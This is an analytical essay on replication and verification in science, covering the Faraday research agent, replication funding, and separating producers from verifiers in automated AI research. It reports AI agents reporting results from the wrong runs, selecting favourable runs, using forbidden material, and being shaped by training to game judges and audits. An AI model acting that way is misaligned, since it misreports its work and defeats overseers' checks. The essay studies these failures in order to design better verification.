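| Has the right panels and axes, and earns half marks for admitting the contradiction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

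Three rubrics that the team sampled at random suggest that 0.6 is usually too low. Their resemblance criteria mostly cover whether the figure has the right panels, curves and axes, which a figure that contradicts the paper could also have. The rubrics also give credit for honesty about failures. Under one of them, a figure that contradicts the paper gets no marks for support if the agent doesn't acknowledge the contradiction, but a result that differs because the experiment was smaller can get full marks if the agent clearly explains this.

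However, none of the three describes full marks for showing that the paper is wrong. An agent could therefore earn more by blaming a failed replication on its own small experiment than by disputing the claim. That explanation will often be correct, because the agent has only an hour and a fraction of a processor, but it would earn the same marks when it isn't.

The criterion for using the computing budget can also favour agreement with the original claim. One sample rubric gives full marks to an agent that notices the expected pattern is missing, adjusts the training settings and tries again. This is ordinary debugging if the claim is true, but p-hacking if it is false. The ICML challenge avoided part of this problem by paying verifiers the same for confirming a claim as for refuting it.

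Because training compares attempts at the same task, the penalty for contradicting a paper matters only when the attempts reach different conclusions. If all eight attempts contradict the paper and score 0.6, none has an advantage. If one attempt confirms a false claim and scores 1.0, it has an advantage of 0.4, while each of the others has a disadvantage of about 0.06. Faraday can't learn to confirm a false claim by chance, but it could learn habits that make a false confirmation more likely, such as stopping as soon as the expected pattern appears.

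Falck and colleagues came close to testing this. They used an AI model to create 20 variants of tasks from ten papers, rewriting the text and figure together. Ten variants kept the original setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For example, one paper showed that a correction in a training method prevents instability, and its variant claimed the correction was unnecessary. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants. The team cautiously interprets this as a sign that Faraday can innovate.

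That score is hard to interpret for the reversed claims. If the original finding is true, a sound experiment should usually contradict the rewritten paper. Faraday may have scored well by reporting the contradiction honestly, or by finding a setting in which the false claim appeared to hold. Counting how often Faraday rejected the reversed claims would help distinguish these explanations. The team also warns that it never validated the judge on such tasks.

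### One model as coder, judge and rival

GPT-5.5 writes Faraday's code, judges the result and is also one of the models Faraday is compared with. If it misinterprets a paper's method while programming, it may make the same mistake while judging and miss the error. A bias toward its own style of code when judging could contribute to Faraday's lead over Claude, but it couldn't easily explain the lead over GPT-5.5, since GPT-5.5 wrote the code for both.

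Faraday also trained on this judge's scores, while its rivals did not. Hiding the rubrics makes them harder to exploit, and Faraday's success on the 68 test tasks shows that it had not just learned the requirements of individual training tasks. But the same model wrote all the rubrics from the same general instructions, and the same judge applied them, so Faraday could have learned what that judge tends to score highly without seeing the rubrics. Scoring the test tasks with a judge from another developer would be a simple way to check this.

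The integrity criterion is meant to catch fabricated results and other cheating. It would be a weak deterrent on its own, because losing all the integrity marks only lowers the average to 0.8. But the sample rubrics also penalise fabrication under other criteria, and the judge can read the full record of the work and rerun code. However, the judge can't repeat a long experiment in ten minutes, whereas the PaperBench team reran every submission.

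Some check for cheating is clearly necessary, because Starace and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden online material in 10 of 646 runs. Faraday's integrity scores are weak evidence that the safeguard works, because a judge that missed cheating would also give high scores. A stronger test would be to plant fabricated results among real ones and count how many the judge caught, but Falck and colleagues don't report one.

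### What agreement with a paper is worth

When a claim is true, the published result works like an answer key. An agent that guesses wrongly about a missing detail will often fail to reproduce that result, so the reward could teach it to fill gaps in a paper's description correctly. Such gaps caused many of the discrepancies when other agents tried to rewrite social science analyses. Falck and colleagues chose highly cited, well-regarded papers, so most of the claims were probably true and the reward was probably sound for most tasks.

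A confirmation from such an agent could still be poor evidence that a claim is true. If an agent confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16. If training for agreement led it to confirm 40% of false claims, its confirmation would only double those odds. Nobody has measured how often Faraday confirms false claims.

Faraday's failure to replicate a claim doesn't show that the claim is false either. It failed to replicate several results that the team believes are rigorous, and the team doesn't claim that any failure casts doubt on the original research.

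False claims will matter more if the method is scaled up. Falck and colleagues estimate that three leading machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, and they accept that some of the results won't replicate. They say training at this scale would require judges that recognise such results and agents that report them honestly. Reversed claims could provide some practice at this, as long as the original finding is well established and an agent can earn full marks for rejecting the reversed version.

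## What replication costs and what it misses

Faraday can attempt a replication in an hour because replicating its papers takes only code and a processor. Most studies in medicine and the social sciences need new patients, animals or participants, and funders have usually preferred to spend their money on new findings. In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Lakens and a colleague pressed the Dutch Research Council to support replication, and the council replied by asking for innovative elements (Lakens, 2016). In 2016, it became the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), a retrospective by three of the council's staff.

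### Ten years of Dutch grants

The first programme spent €3 million on 24 projects, or about €125,000 each. Every project had to repeat "cornerstone research", meaning work with substantial consequences for theory or policy. Teams could either reanalyse the original data or collect new data under the original protocol.

In *Replication studies in the Netherlands*, Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from these projects, which many of them had worked on. They warn funders that a replication typically costs more than the original study. Standards for statistical power have risen, so a replication often needs a larger sample. The original researchers may also have forgotten details or lost their materials, and one team had to run extra studies to show that its stimuli worked like the originals. Derksen and colleagues give no figures comparing the costs, and as grantees they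 have an interest in larger grants, but the cancer biology project ran into similar obstacles.

Many of the grantees also felt constrained by the requirement to follow the original protocol. One team, repeating old studies of how people's pupils respond to pictures, used a replica of the original slide projector. The projector distorted the results, so the team switched to a computer monitor.

Many grantees wanted replication to compete for ordinary research grants. The programme's evaluators thought it was too soon for that and recommended keeping separate funding, according to Open Science NL's *Work programme 2026-2027*. VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025) reports that a further round in 2025 awarded €5.2 million to 27 projects. That round allowed slight changes to the original design. Another €3 million is due in 2027.

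### NIH's plan loses its replication centres

NIH, with an annual budget of $47.2 billion, could pay for far more replication. In Undark's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2017), its principal deputy director said the need was smaller in the United States because private foundations had stepped in. Congressional appropriators later provided $10 million for replication experiments and fraud detection, according to the Good Science Project, which follows research policy.

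In 2026, NIH proposed a much larger programme called R3PEATS. The January version, *R3PEATS*, gave $100 million of its five-year, $175 million budget to centres that would replicate important biomedical studies. The May revision, *R3PEATS* (2026), reduced this to $74.4 million out of $161.7 million. By September the total had risen to $174 million, but the plan no longer included the centres. The magazine Reason reported in October that NIH had earmarked none of the budget for replicating published findings. NIH divided the money among "multi-team triangulation", a research network, "grassroots rigor projects", awards for scholars, and its own staff and workshops.

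Reason blames NIH's advisory council, most of whose members are researchers with NIH funding. Council members worried that a small group would choose which studies to repeat, and that replications might reopen established science or discourage innovation. In Reason's view, NIH asked its grantees whether it should check their work, and they said no. NIH, by contrast, says the council was enthusiastic about the programme but wanted more emphasis on rigour in original research and a role for more laboratories.

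Despite its conflict of interest, the council had a reasonable worry about who chooses the studies, since a committee could target its members' rivals. NIH could have addressed that objection by choosing studies at random.

Reason calculates that $174 million would buy a few thousand replications at about $50,000 per paper. That is roughly the cost of replicating one laboratory experiment, but the cancer project completed about two experiments per paper, so each paper cost more than $100,000 to replicate. Replicating a clinical trial would cost far more.

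NIH argues that the underlying problem is what researchers get rewarded for. In its slides for the May meeting, NIH (2026) says that academic culture and the cost of well-designed studies discourage replication, and that lasting change requires education, better metrics and accountability. In June, NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) asked the public how to reward rigour instead of counting publications and citations. New incentives could prevent more false claims than a few thousand replications would find.

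NIH will struggle to tell whether the new incentives work unless someone replicates some of the results. Replicating a random sample of 400 findings would let NIH estimate the replication rate to within about five percentage points. At the cancer project's price per experiment, that would cost $21 million, about an eighth of the budget.

NIH also runs a Replication Prize, which pays $5,000 for an idea about what to replicate and $50,000 for an exemplary replication effort. According to WashU, one of the larger prizes went to LATCH, a system that uses AI to turn clinical questions into analyses of electronic health records. Its developers replicated findings from 20 published studies in 3 to 15 minutes each.

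### The "gold standard science" order

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that sets out nine principles for federal agencies. The principles include reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty and acceptance of negative results. NIH responded with a plan that mostly describes policies it already had.

Supporters can point out that reformers had been asking for much of this for years. The order also criticises agencies for relying on worst-case assumptions, and one of its examples is an assessment of the danger lobster fishing poses to whales. A federal appeals court had already rejected that assessment.

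Critics objected mainly to how the order would be enforced. An appointee chosen by the agency's head oversees complaints, which can lead to corrections of scientific information and disciplinary referrals. Critics feared that political appointees would use the principles to dismiss evidence they disliked. Thousands of scientists signed a critical open letter organised by the campaign group Stand Up for Science.

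In 1993, the Six Cities study used confidential health records to link air pollution to higher death rates. Opponents of regulation objected that outsiders couldn't check the data. The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by government and industry, then arranged for an independent team to see the records, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main results. Yet in January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not available for independent validation. A court threw the rule out within weeks.

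Reproducibility is a good principle, but officials can apply it selectively by demanding replication of an unwelcome study and accepting a convenient one unchecked. They could also demand replication of studies of events that nobody can repeat, such as an epidemic or an oil spill. A fair policy would apply the same standard to evidence on both sides of a decision and count an independent check of confidential data.

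### Which claims are worth checking

A funder that can afford only a few replications needs some way to choose. One approach is to estimate the expected benefit of each check:

expected benefit = loss if the claim is false × chance that it is false × chance that the check detects this × chance that anyone acts on the result

The loss should include only what people could still avoid, because a replication can't recover money already spent. Suppose a health service will waste $500,000 on a programme if the supporting claim is false. The claim has a 50% chance of being false, the replication would detect a false claim 90% of the time, and the service would then have a 30% chance of cancelling the programme. The expected benefit is $67,500, so a replication costing $20,000 looks worthwhile. If the chance of cancellation is only 5%, the benefit falls to $11,250 and the replication costs more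 than that. The replication breaks even when the chance of cancellation is about 9%.

The Dutch rule about cornerstone research covers only the first of these factors, influence. Replicating an influential claim may be of little use if the claim is almost certainly true or its users are unwilling to change course. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* criticised an earlier NIH initiative for letting the original researchers veto publication of a replication's results. If they vetoed failed replications, hardly anyone could act on those failures.

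The formula also omits the harm from wrongly discrediting a true claim. Suppose that abandoning the programme when it works would also cost $500,000, and the service still acts on 30% of failed replications:

| Chance the claim is false | Chance a true claim fails the check | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net, before the $20,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | $67,500 | $15,000 | $52,500 |
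| 10% | 20% | $13,500 | $27,000 | −$13,500 |
| 10% | 5% | $13,500 | $6,750 | $6,750 |

In the second row, the replication does more harm than good even if it is free. After a failed replication, the claim still has a 67% chance of being true, so the service would be wrong to cancel the programme on that evidence alone. In the third row, a more powerful replication reduces the harm but still isn't worth $20,000.

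These probabilities are guesses, although a prediction market could help estimate the chance that a claim is false. The calculation is most useful for finding the factor that makes a replication pointless. Often that factor is a low chance that anyone will act on the result, which a funder can raise by finding out who is about to rely on the claim and when they will decide.

### Results that repeat and are still wrong

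Even a large and careful replication may have almost no chance of detecting a false claim if it shares the original study's flaw. For example, rerunning an analysis that has data leakage repeats the leakage.

One of the Dutch projects tested a finding about self-control and the brain. The finding replicated when the team analysed its data with the original method, which researchers now consider flawed, but not when it used an updated method. A verifier who had followed the original protocol exactly would have reported a successful replication.

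Replication can also miss a flaw in the measure. *When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2015) discusses research on police line-ups, which often scored a procedure by dividing the rate at which witnesses identified guilty suspects by the rate for innocent ones. Suppose witnesses identify 77% of guilty suspects and 23% of innocent ones, a ratio of 3.3. A new procedure makes them more cautious, and the rates fall to 50% and 6.7%, a ratio of 7.5. Under a standard model of memory, the witnesses have only become less willing to choose and are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Every replication that used this ratio would still favour the new procedure.

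Confounding can produce equally consistent errors. Many observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, but these women also tended to be healthier and better off. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo, found no protection and somewhat more heart disease in the hormone group. Researchers still debate whether the effect depends on the age at which women start treatment. LATCH could repeat an observational study like the earlier ones in minutes, but it would probably reproduce the error unless its analysis removed the confounding.

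Other findings are true only of the people studied. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in about 12% of Black patients whose readings looked safe, compared with about 4% of white patients. Repeated tests on mostly white patients would have kept confirming that the devices were accurate enough.

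Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Repeating experiments is not enough*, recommend triangulation, which tests a claim with several methods that have different weaknesses. The randomised trial of hormones tested the observational studies' findings in this way. Teams funded by NIH's $45 million for "multi-team triangulation" could therefore find errors that the agency's abandoned replication centres would have missed, if they test claims people already rely on. But when different methods disagree, it is harder to tell whether the original result was a fluke or the methods measured different things. A direct replication helps answer that, so the two approaches work better together.

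### Failed replications, then fabricated data

A failed replication may not reveal why the original result was wrong. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Two of their experiments were in a laboratory. In the third, customers of a car insurance company reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more. Since higher mileage can raise premiums, their higher figures looked like greater honesty.

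In 2020, the original authors and two colleagues reported that the effect did not appear in five related experiments or in a large, preregistered replication of one of the laboratory studies. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had average odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before anyone signed the form, and they posted the insurance data.

The following year, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published evidence on their blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated those data, after anonymous researchers first found the problems. Real drivers cluster around typical distances, but in this file every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. People also tend to round their mileage, but the later readings showed no sign of rounding. The authors accepted that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.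 Dan Ariely, the author who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

Rerunning the original analysis on the posted file would have confirmed the published result. The failed replications gave good reason to doubt the effect, but a fluke in the original result could have explained them as well as fraud could. People found the fraud by examining individual values in the raw data, which they couldn't do until eight years after publication.

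### Few people stop citing the original

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations to papers tested in three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations on average, and the gap did not change after the failures were published. Only 12% of later citations to those papers acknowledged the failure.

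The first of these findings is less secure than the others. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used a machine learning model to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers and found no relation between those estimates and citations. Their estimates are much less reliable than actual replications but cover a far broader sample.

Later studies found that failed replications have little effect on citations of the original study. Von Hippel (2022) examined 98 papers from the 2015 psychology project and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication. Schafmeister (2021) also found little change, but it mostly covered the same papers, so it is not independent confirmation.

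Many citing authors may not have known about a replication reported among 99 others. But even after four prominent replications, each involving many laboratories, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) found that favourable citations fell only slightly and most articles citing the original study did not mention the replication. Derksen and colleagues report that the Dutch replication on self-control had no citations more than a year after publication, while the original had gained over a hundred. They suggest that journals add links from original papers to their replications.

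Citations are only a rough guide to whether anyone acts on a result. A health service could cancel a programme while academics kept citing the study behind it. Still, a funder should not assume that publishing a failed replication will be enough to change what people do.

### Replicators' claims need checking too

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported more hopeful results in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Four laboratories used large samples, preregistration and other rigorous practices to establish 16 new findings, then tried to replicate one another's work. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, with effects almost as large as the originals. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, was a coauthor.

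*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after Bak-Coleman and Devezer showed that it wrongly stated that all its analyses were preregistered. The researchers had registered plans for the individual experiments but not for the analysis behind the paper's title. The project's original aim was to study whether effects shrink as researchers repeat them. The editors also objected that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other concerns.

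The retracted study had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so even with a perfect registration it could not have shown that rigorous practices caused the high replication rate. But the retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false or that the practices don't help.

Cristian Mesquida and Lakens received one of the 2025 Dutch grants to test whether the large replication projects' power analyses can be reproduced, according to META Eindhoven's *Vlasta Sikimić, Cristian Mesquida and Daniel Lakens Receive Funding*. If a project had less power than reported, its failed replications are weaker evidence against the original findings.

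## Separating producer from verifier in automated research

Scientists do not usually referee their own papers, but in many AI research systems the same model designs the experiments, runs them, writes the paper and reviews it. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that feed their results back into the next round of research. Only one had outside validation of those results, and that system predates large language models.

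### What agents did and what they reported

In *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, nine agents each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checked whether each paper matched the agent's files, and only 21 of the 135 passed. The agents rarely seem to have invented their results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 211 reported results from these papers and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent reported the baseline's score as its own method's. The sample over-represented numbers that a program had already traced, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

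A verifier who only searches the files for a reported number will miss most of these errors. In this sample, at least 87% of the unsupported numbers passed this search.

Misattribution sounds more innocent than fabrication, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues mainly recommend better record-keeping. But careless errors should hurt the agent's own method about as often as they help it, and nobody has yet counted how many of these errors went each way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe another 2026 test, InnovationEval, in which agents more clearly selected favorable results. The agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

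Code can also differ from the paper that describes it. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because data or trained models were missing. In 28 of the other 96, the code was inconsistent with the report. The most common problems were data leakage and a method that differed substantially from its description. The reported numbers reproduced in 33 projects, but eight of these had inconsistent code, and a verifier who only reran the experiments would have passed them.

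Reading the paper without running anything is weaker still. Times Higher Education describes a study in which 936 agents spent 12 weeks on research, produced 936 papers and exchanged criticism in 229 chat rooms. Agents often corrected their own claims in public, but the researchers concluded that discussion alone did not ensure rigour. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal for the agents' work, where running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly found that three coding agents' papers all scored lower once reviewers could also see the files behind them.

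Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested an automated research system with and without checks on its claims. Without checks, all its claims of success lacked evidence. Checking for evidence afterwards reduced the unsupported share to 25%, and also requiring approval before the work began reduced it to zero. This is a developer's test of their own system, and evidence that an agent completed a task doesn't show that the study was sound. But the fall from 25% to zero suggests that it helps to settle in advance what will count as success.

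### A procedure for separating the roles

Suppose an agent plans to test whether a new training method makes a model more accurate. The following procedure would keep it from judging its own work:

1. Before seeing any results, the producer records the claim, the baseline, the pass criterion and every planned run, such as 12 seeds for each of two methods.
2. When the work is finished, the system freezes the data, code and logs, including those of failed runs.
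3. After submission, someone other than the producer assigns a verifier.
4. The verifier reads the code, reruns the original experiment, and then tests the claim with new seeds or data that the producer never had.
5. The verifier earns the same for confirming the claim, refuting it or finding the evidence inconclusive.
6. If the producer disputes the verdict, a third party decides.

Two recent designs cover parts of this separation. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes study contracts, which a person approves before the agent runs the study. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, software that turns a research claim into an automatic test.

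| Step | Study contracts | ARATest |
|---|---|---|
| Fix claims and criteria | A person approves the contract | The agent states a testable version of each claim |
| Freeze the record | Changing the approved plan cancels the approval | Saved evidence lets anyone recompute a verdict |
| Assign the verifier afterwards | No rule | No rule |
| Rerun, then use new seeds or data | Compares the planned runs with those that took place | Repeats the original setting, then changes one thing |
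| Pay equally for any verdict | No rule | No rule, but allows an inconclusive verdict |
| Settle disputes | A person must approve exceptions | The user decides whether a failed test reveals a real defect |

The list of planned runs prevents a simple form of selective reporting. Suppose the agent planned 24 runs, 12 for each of two methods, but reports only 20, leaving out the new method's four lowest scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a new method that changes nothing will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. The 20 results may look consistent to a reader who doesn't know about the other four.

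Waks and Glocker gave 18 AI models the files from eight deliberately flawed studies, without the contracts. At least 16 models noticed each of the six flaws that showed up as a contradiction or an obvious gap, such as unequal computing budgets. Only two noticed that a study had no rule for splitting its data, and only one noticed a missing results file. Greater skill would not fully solve this problem, because a missing file is a fault only if the study was supposed to produce it. No model declared a flawed study sound, and the models mostly abstained when they found no defect. A simple program caught all eight flaws, but its task was much easier because it had the contracts and a rule written for each flaw.

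Freezing the files proves only that nobody changed them later. If the agent wrote a false log, the frozen copy will be false too. Waks and Glocker therefore assume that the agent cannot rewrite the observations. They also acknowledge that parts of their system are unfinished, that they haven't tested whether contracts improve research, and that an agent rewarded for approved claims could propose narrow studies almost certain to pass.

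ARATest also specifies in advance whether a claim applies to each seed or to the average across seeds. In one experiment, the claim was that a statistical method would detect a difference in 13% to 23% of trials, averaged across seeds. One of the three seeds gave 23.5%, but the claim held because the average was 20.75%. A verifier who chose the criterion after seeing the results could have rejected the claim because of the one high seed.

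New seeds help only if the existing evidence did not already use them. In a later trial, AI agents ran ARATest's experiments without human review. Four batches of runs confirmed a claim about this method, but in three the agent had reused a seed or data order from the existing evidence. Whoever assigns the verifier should therefore also choose the seeds.

The trial also showed that automated verification is still unreliable, since only seven of its 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports. With ARATest, He and colleagues could faithfully express only 54 of 243 claims from 33 existing research records and link them to evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of check. AI systems wrote and reviewed the tests, and nobody knows whether human experts would accept them.

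ARATest reached a definite verdict on 40 of the 54 claims, and eight of those 40 failed. Four failures came from the papers or their data, including two numerical errors that the authors confirmed. The other four arose when an AI system converted the papers into ARATest's format, for example by swapping two columns of a table. If producers had lost a reward for each failure, half of the penalties would have been wrong, which is a strong argument for allowing appeals.

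The rule on equal pay fixes a fault in the ICML challenge, which paid nothing for inconclusive results. Verifiers need to be free to report such results, because people could trace more than half of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checking program could not certify. However, a verifier can collect a flat fee without doing any work. The organiser could mix in some claims with known answers and pay a bonus for judging those correctly. Similarly, He and colleagues used planted errors to test their software, though a verifier trained on planted errors might miss other kinds.

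### How often to audit

Checking every claim would be expensive, but occasional audits can deter false claims if the penalty is large enough. Let G be what a producer gains from a false claim that goes unnoticed, and L what it loses if a verifier catches it. If verifiers audit a share a of all claims and detect a share d of the false ones they audit, the expected payoff from a false claim is:

(1 − ad)G − adL

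This is negative when ad is greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, verifiers must catch more than 20% of all false claims. With a detection rate of 60%, they must audit more than one claim in three. The table shows the minimum audit rate for other values.

| Loss if caught | 20% of false claims detected | 60% detected | 90% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | Impossible | 83% | 56% |
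| Four times the gain | 100% | 33% | 22% |
| Nine times the gain | 50% | 17% | 11% |

Larger penalties reduce the number of audits needed to deter false claims, but they make false alarms more harmful. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that ReAgent, their auditing system, correctly flagged 23 of the 28 projects with inconsistent code but wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Suppose a verifier with that false alarm rate audits one claim in three, and each flagged claim loses its reward and incurs a penalty of four times that reward. A producer whose claims are all sound would still lose about 39% of its expected reward. Raising the penalty to nine times the reward would increase the loss to about 78%.

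Audits also need to be unpredictable. Prediction markets could direct extra audits to doubtful claims, as long as every claim still has some chance of being audited.

The formula assumes that all false claims are equally easy to detect, which is dangerous when the producer is an agent in training. Suppose five-eighths of the agent's false claims are invented numbers, which auditors detect 90% of the time, and the rest are results from selected runs, which they detect 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 60%, so auditing just over a third of claims appears to be enough.

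At that audit rate, and with a penalty of four times the gain, inventing a number loses about half of G on average, while selecting runs earns about 0.8G. Training will therefore discourage invention and strengthen selection, until nearly all the remaining false claims are the kind auditors miss. Even if every claim were then audited, selecting runs would still earn 0.5G on average. The agent needn't understand the audit or intend to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever earns reward.

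Developers could keep some audit methods out of training and use them only to evaluate the agent. If an agent's scores rise under the training audit but not under the others, it has probably learned what the training audit misses. Faraday's developers could not run this comparison with a single judge.

Partial checks can already give a misleading impression of an agent. On *Into the Unknown*, the official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost equally for integrity, but a program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers and only 14% of Claude's. They suggest that the judge checked only a few headline figures, which Claude reported correctly. That explanation is unconfirmed, and there is no evidence that Claude learned in training to focus on those figures. But an audit that checks only headline figures would give an agent little reason to get the others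 right.

### Another model, another company or a person

Adding a second verifier helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If each verifier misses a share p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two independent verifiers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will together miss 12%. The second verifier then catches only 40% of the errors that the first missed, instead of 80%.

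Using the same model again to check work is easy but may add very little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of work containing 150 known errors. A model that reviewed the work in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, versus 27.1% when it kept the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62%. A fresh session removes earlier conversation that might bias the reviewer, but not any blind spots the model acquired in training.

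A different model is more likely to notice different errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song's work as evidence that such a model can find errors the original misses, although the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an automated research system with this kind of check, in which a reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. All five of the system's final runs produced a paper whose results others could recompute, using only a laptop. These checks are therefore practical for small studies.

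Different models can also apply the same standard very differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the benchmark's papers to a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers, but without human verdicts on the other eight, we can't tell which judge was too lenient or too strict.

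A model from another company may also have different incentives, or at least different biases. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every company's agents, and most lenient towards Anthropic's. The difference between companies could easily be due to chance, and the two judges ran in different software. Choosing a verifier from a company with no agent in the comparison would still be sensible. A direct competitor has a conflict of interest too, since it may benefit from finding fault.

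Changing the method can matter more than changing the model. ARATest found all 553 errors that He and colleagues planted in tables of results, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 342 and 319. ARATest already had instructions to test the comparisons containing these errors, so its perfect score doesn't measure whether it would catch mistakes in the instructions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a simple program and an AI verifier worked best together. The AI verifier recognised almost all the properly supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were properly supported.

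Human experts are probably the least likely to share a model's blind spots. The two people who labelled the numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues agreed with each other 94% of the time, and much more closely than the AI verifier agreed with the human labels. But both belonged to the research team, and PaperBench showed that human grading costs far more than an AI judge. Human time may therefore be best spent settling disputes and checking a random sample of AI verifiers' verdicts, including confirmations.

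### Questions that a rerun cannot answer

A study can pass every step of this procedure and still be poor research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed the engineering and needed the researchers' help with only one software bug. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

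The experts' main objections would still have applied if a rerun had reproduced the results. They didn't see why one paper's way of measuring a model's personality traits mattered, and they thought its training dataset was too small and poorly justified. They criticised the other paper for drawing broad conclusions from a few experiments. The agent had recognised a similar weakness in its own final review of that paper but had not produced a better study.

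Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers had worked on the same questions, which made them knowledgeable but perhaps too attached to their own approach. It would be useful to add reviewers without a competing paper.

In the study of 936 agents, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and reproducibility detail but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Rewarding only verified claims could make this weakness worse, because an agent that loses reward for each failed check will have even more reason to choose safe, minor questions. Someone therefore has to judge whether a claim is worth making, preferably before the agent spends money testing it.

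### The case against strict separation

The most obvious objection is that checks take a lot of compute. If a check takes as much as the original experiments, auditing a third of all claims adds a third to the total, not counting extra seeds. Some of ARATest's runs could use two graphics processors for about 20 hours. For very large models, the verifier may have to read the code and logs instead of rerunning the experiments.

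Verification also takes time. An agent in training may need a score within minutes, while a proper rerun can take days. By the time the result arrives, the agent may have changed so much that a penalty no longer has the intended effect. Developers will probably have to use a fast, imperfect judge for most rewards and slower audits to find that judge's mistakes. This compromise is serious because the agent would still learn mainly from a judge with known weaknesses.

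A verifier who arrives at the end may also lack context that would have prevented an error. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an agent was trying to construct a larger set of code words than anyone had published. It was working from a record of 215, but an audit during the run showed that the public record was already 223. Without that audit, the agent would have announced a known result as a discovery. Such internal checks are worth keeping because they take little effort and can stop a mistake early, but they cannot replace the outside check, since the producer still controls them.

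Outside verifiers can also misunderstand what a producer did, and the cancer biology project showed how much they may need the original researchers' help. Letting verifiers question the producer through a recorded channel would reduce this problem. The third party could then check the record to see whether the producer only explained the method or tried to influence the verdict.

Some researchers will object that fixing the criteria in advance prevents an agent from following an unexpected result. Waks and Glocker propose fixing rules for how the plan may change, instead of the exact plan. An agent might be allowed to stop a failing run early, for example, but not to change the baseline. An agent that goes beyond those rules can continue, but must label the result exploratory or get new approval. This seems reasonable, although their system supports only a small part of it so far.

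Secrecy may be the hardest objection to answer. A company has good reasons not to give a competitor its models, data or unpublished ideas, and verification often requires access to all three. Like economics journals that handle confidential data, a company could let an outside verifier work on its computers under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would have to trust the verifier's account, because they couldn't repeat the check. They should also know who pays the verifier, who chooses the claims, and whether the company can block publication of the verdict.
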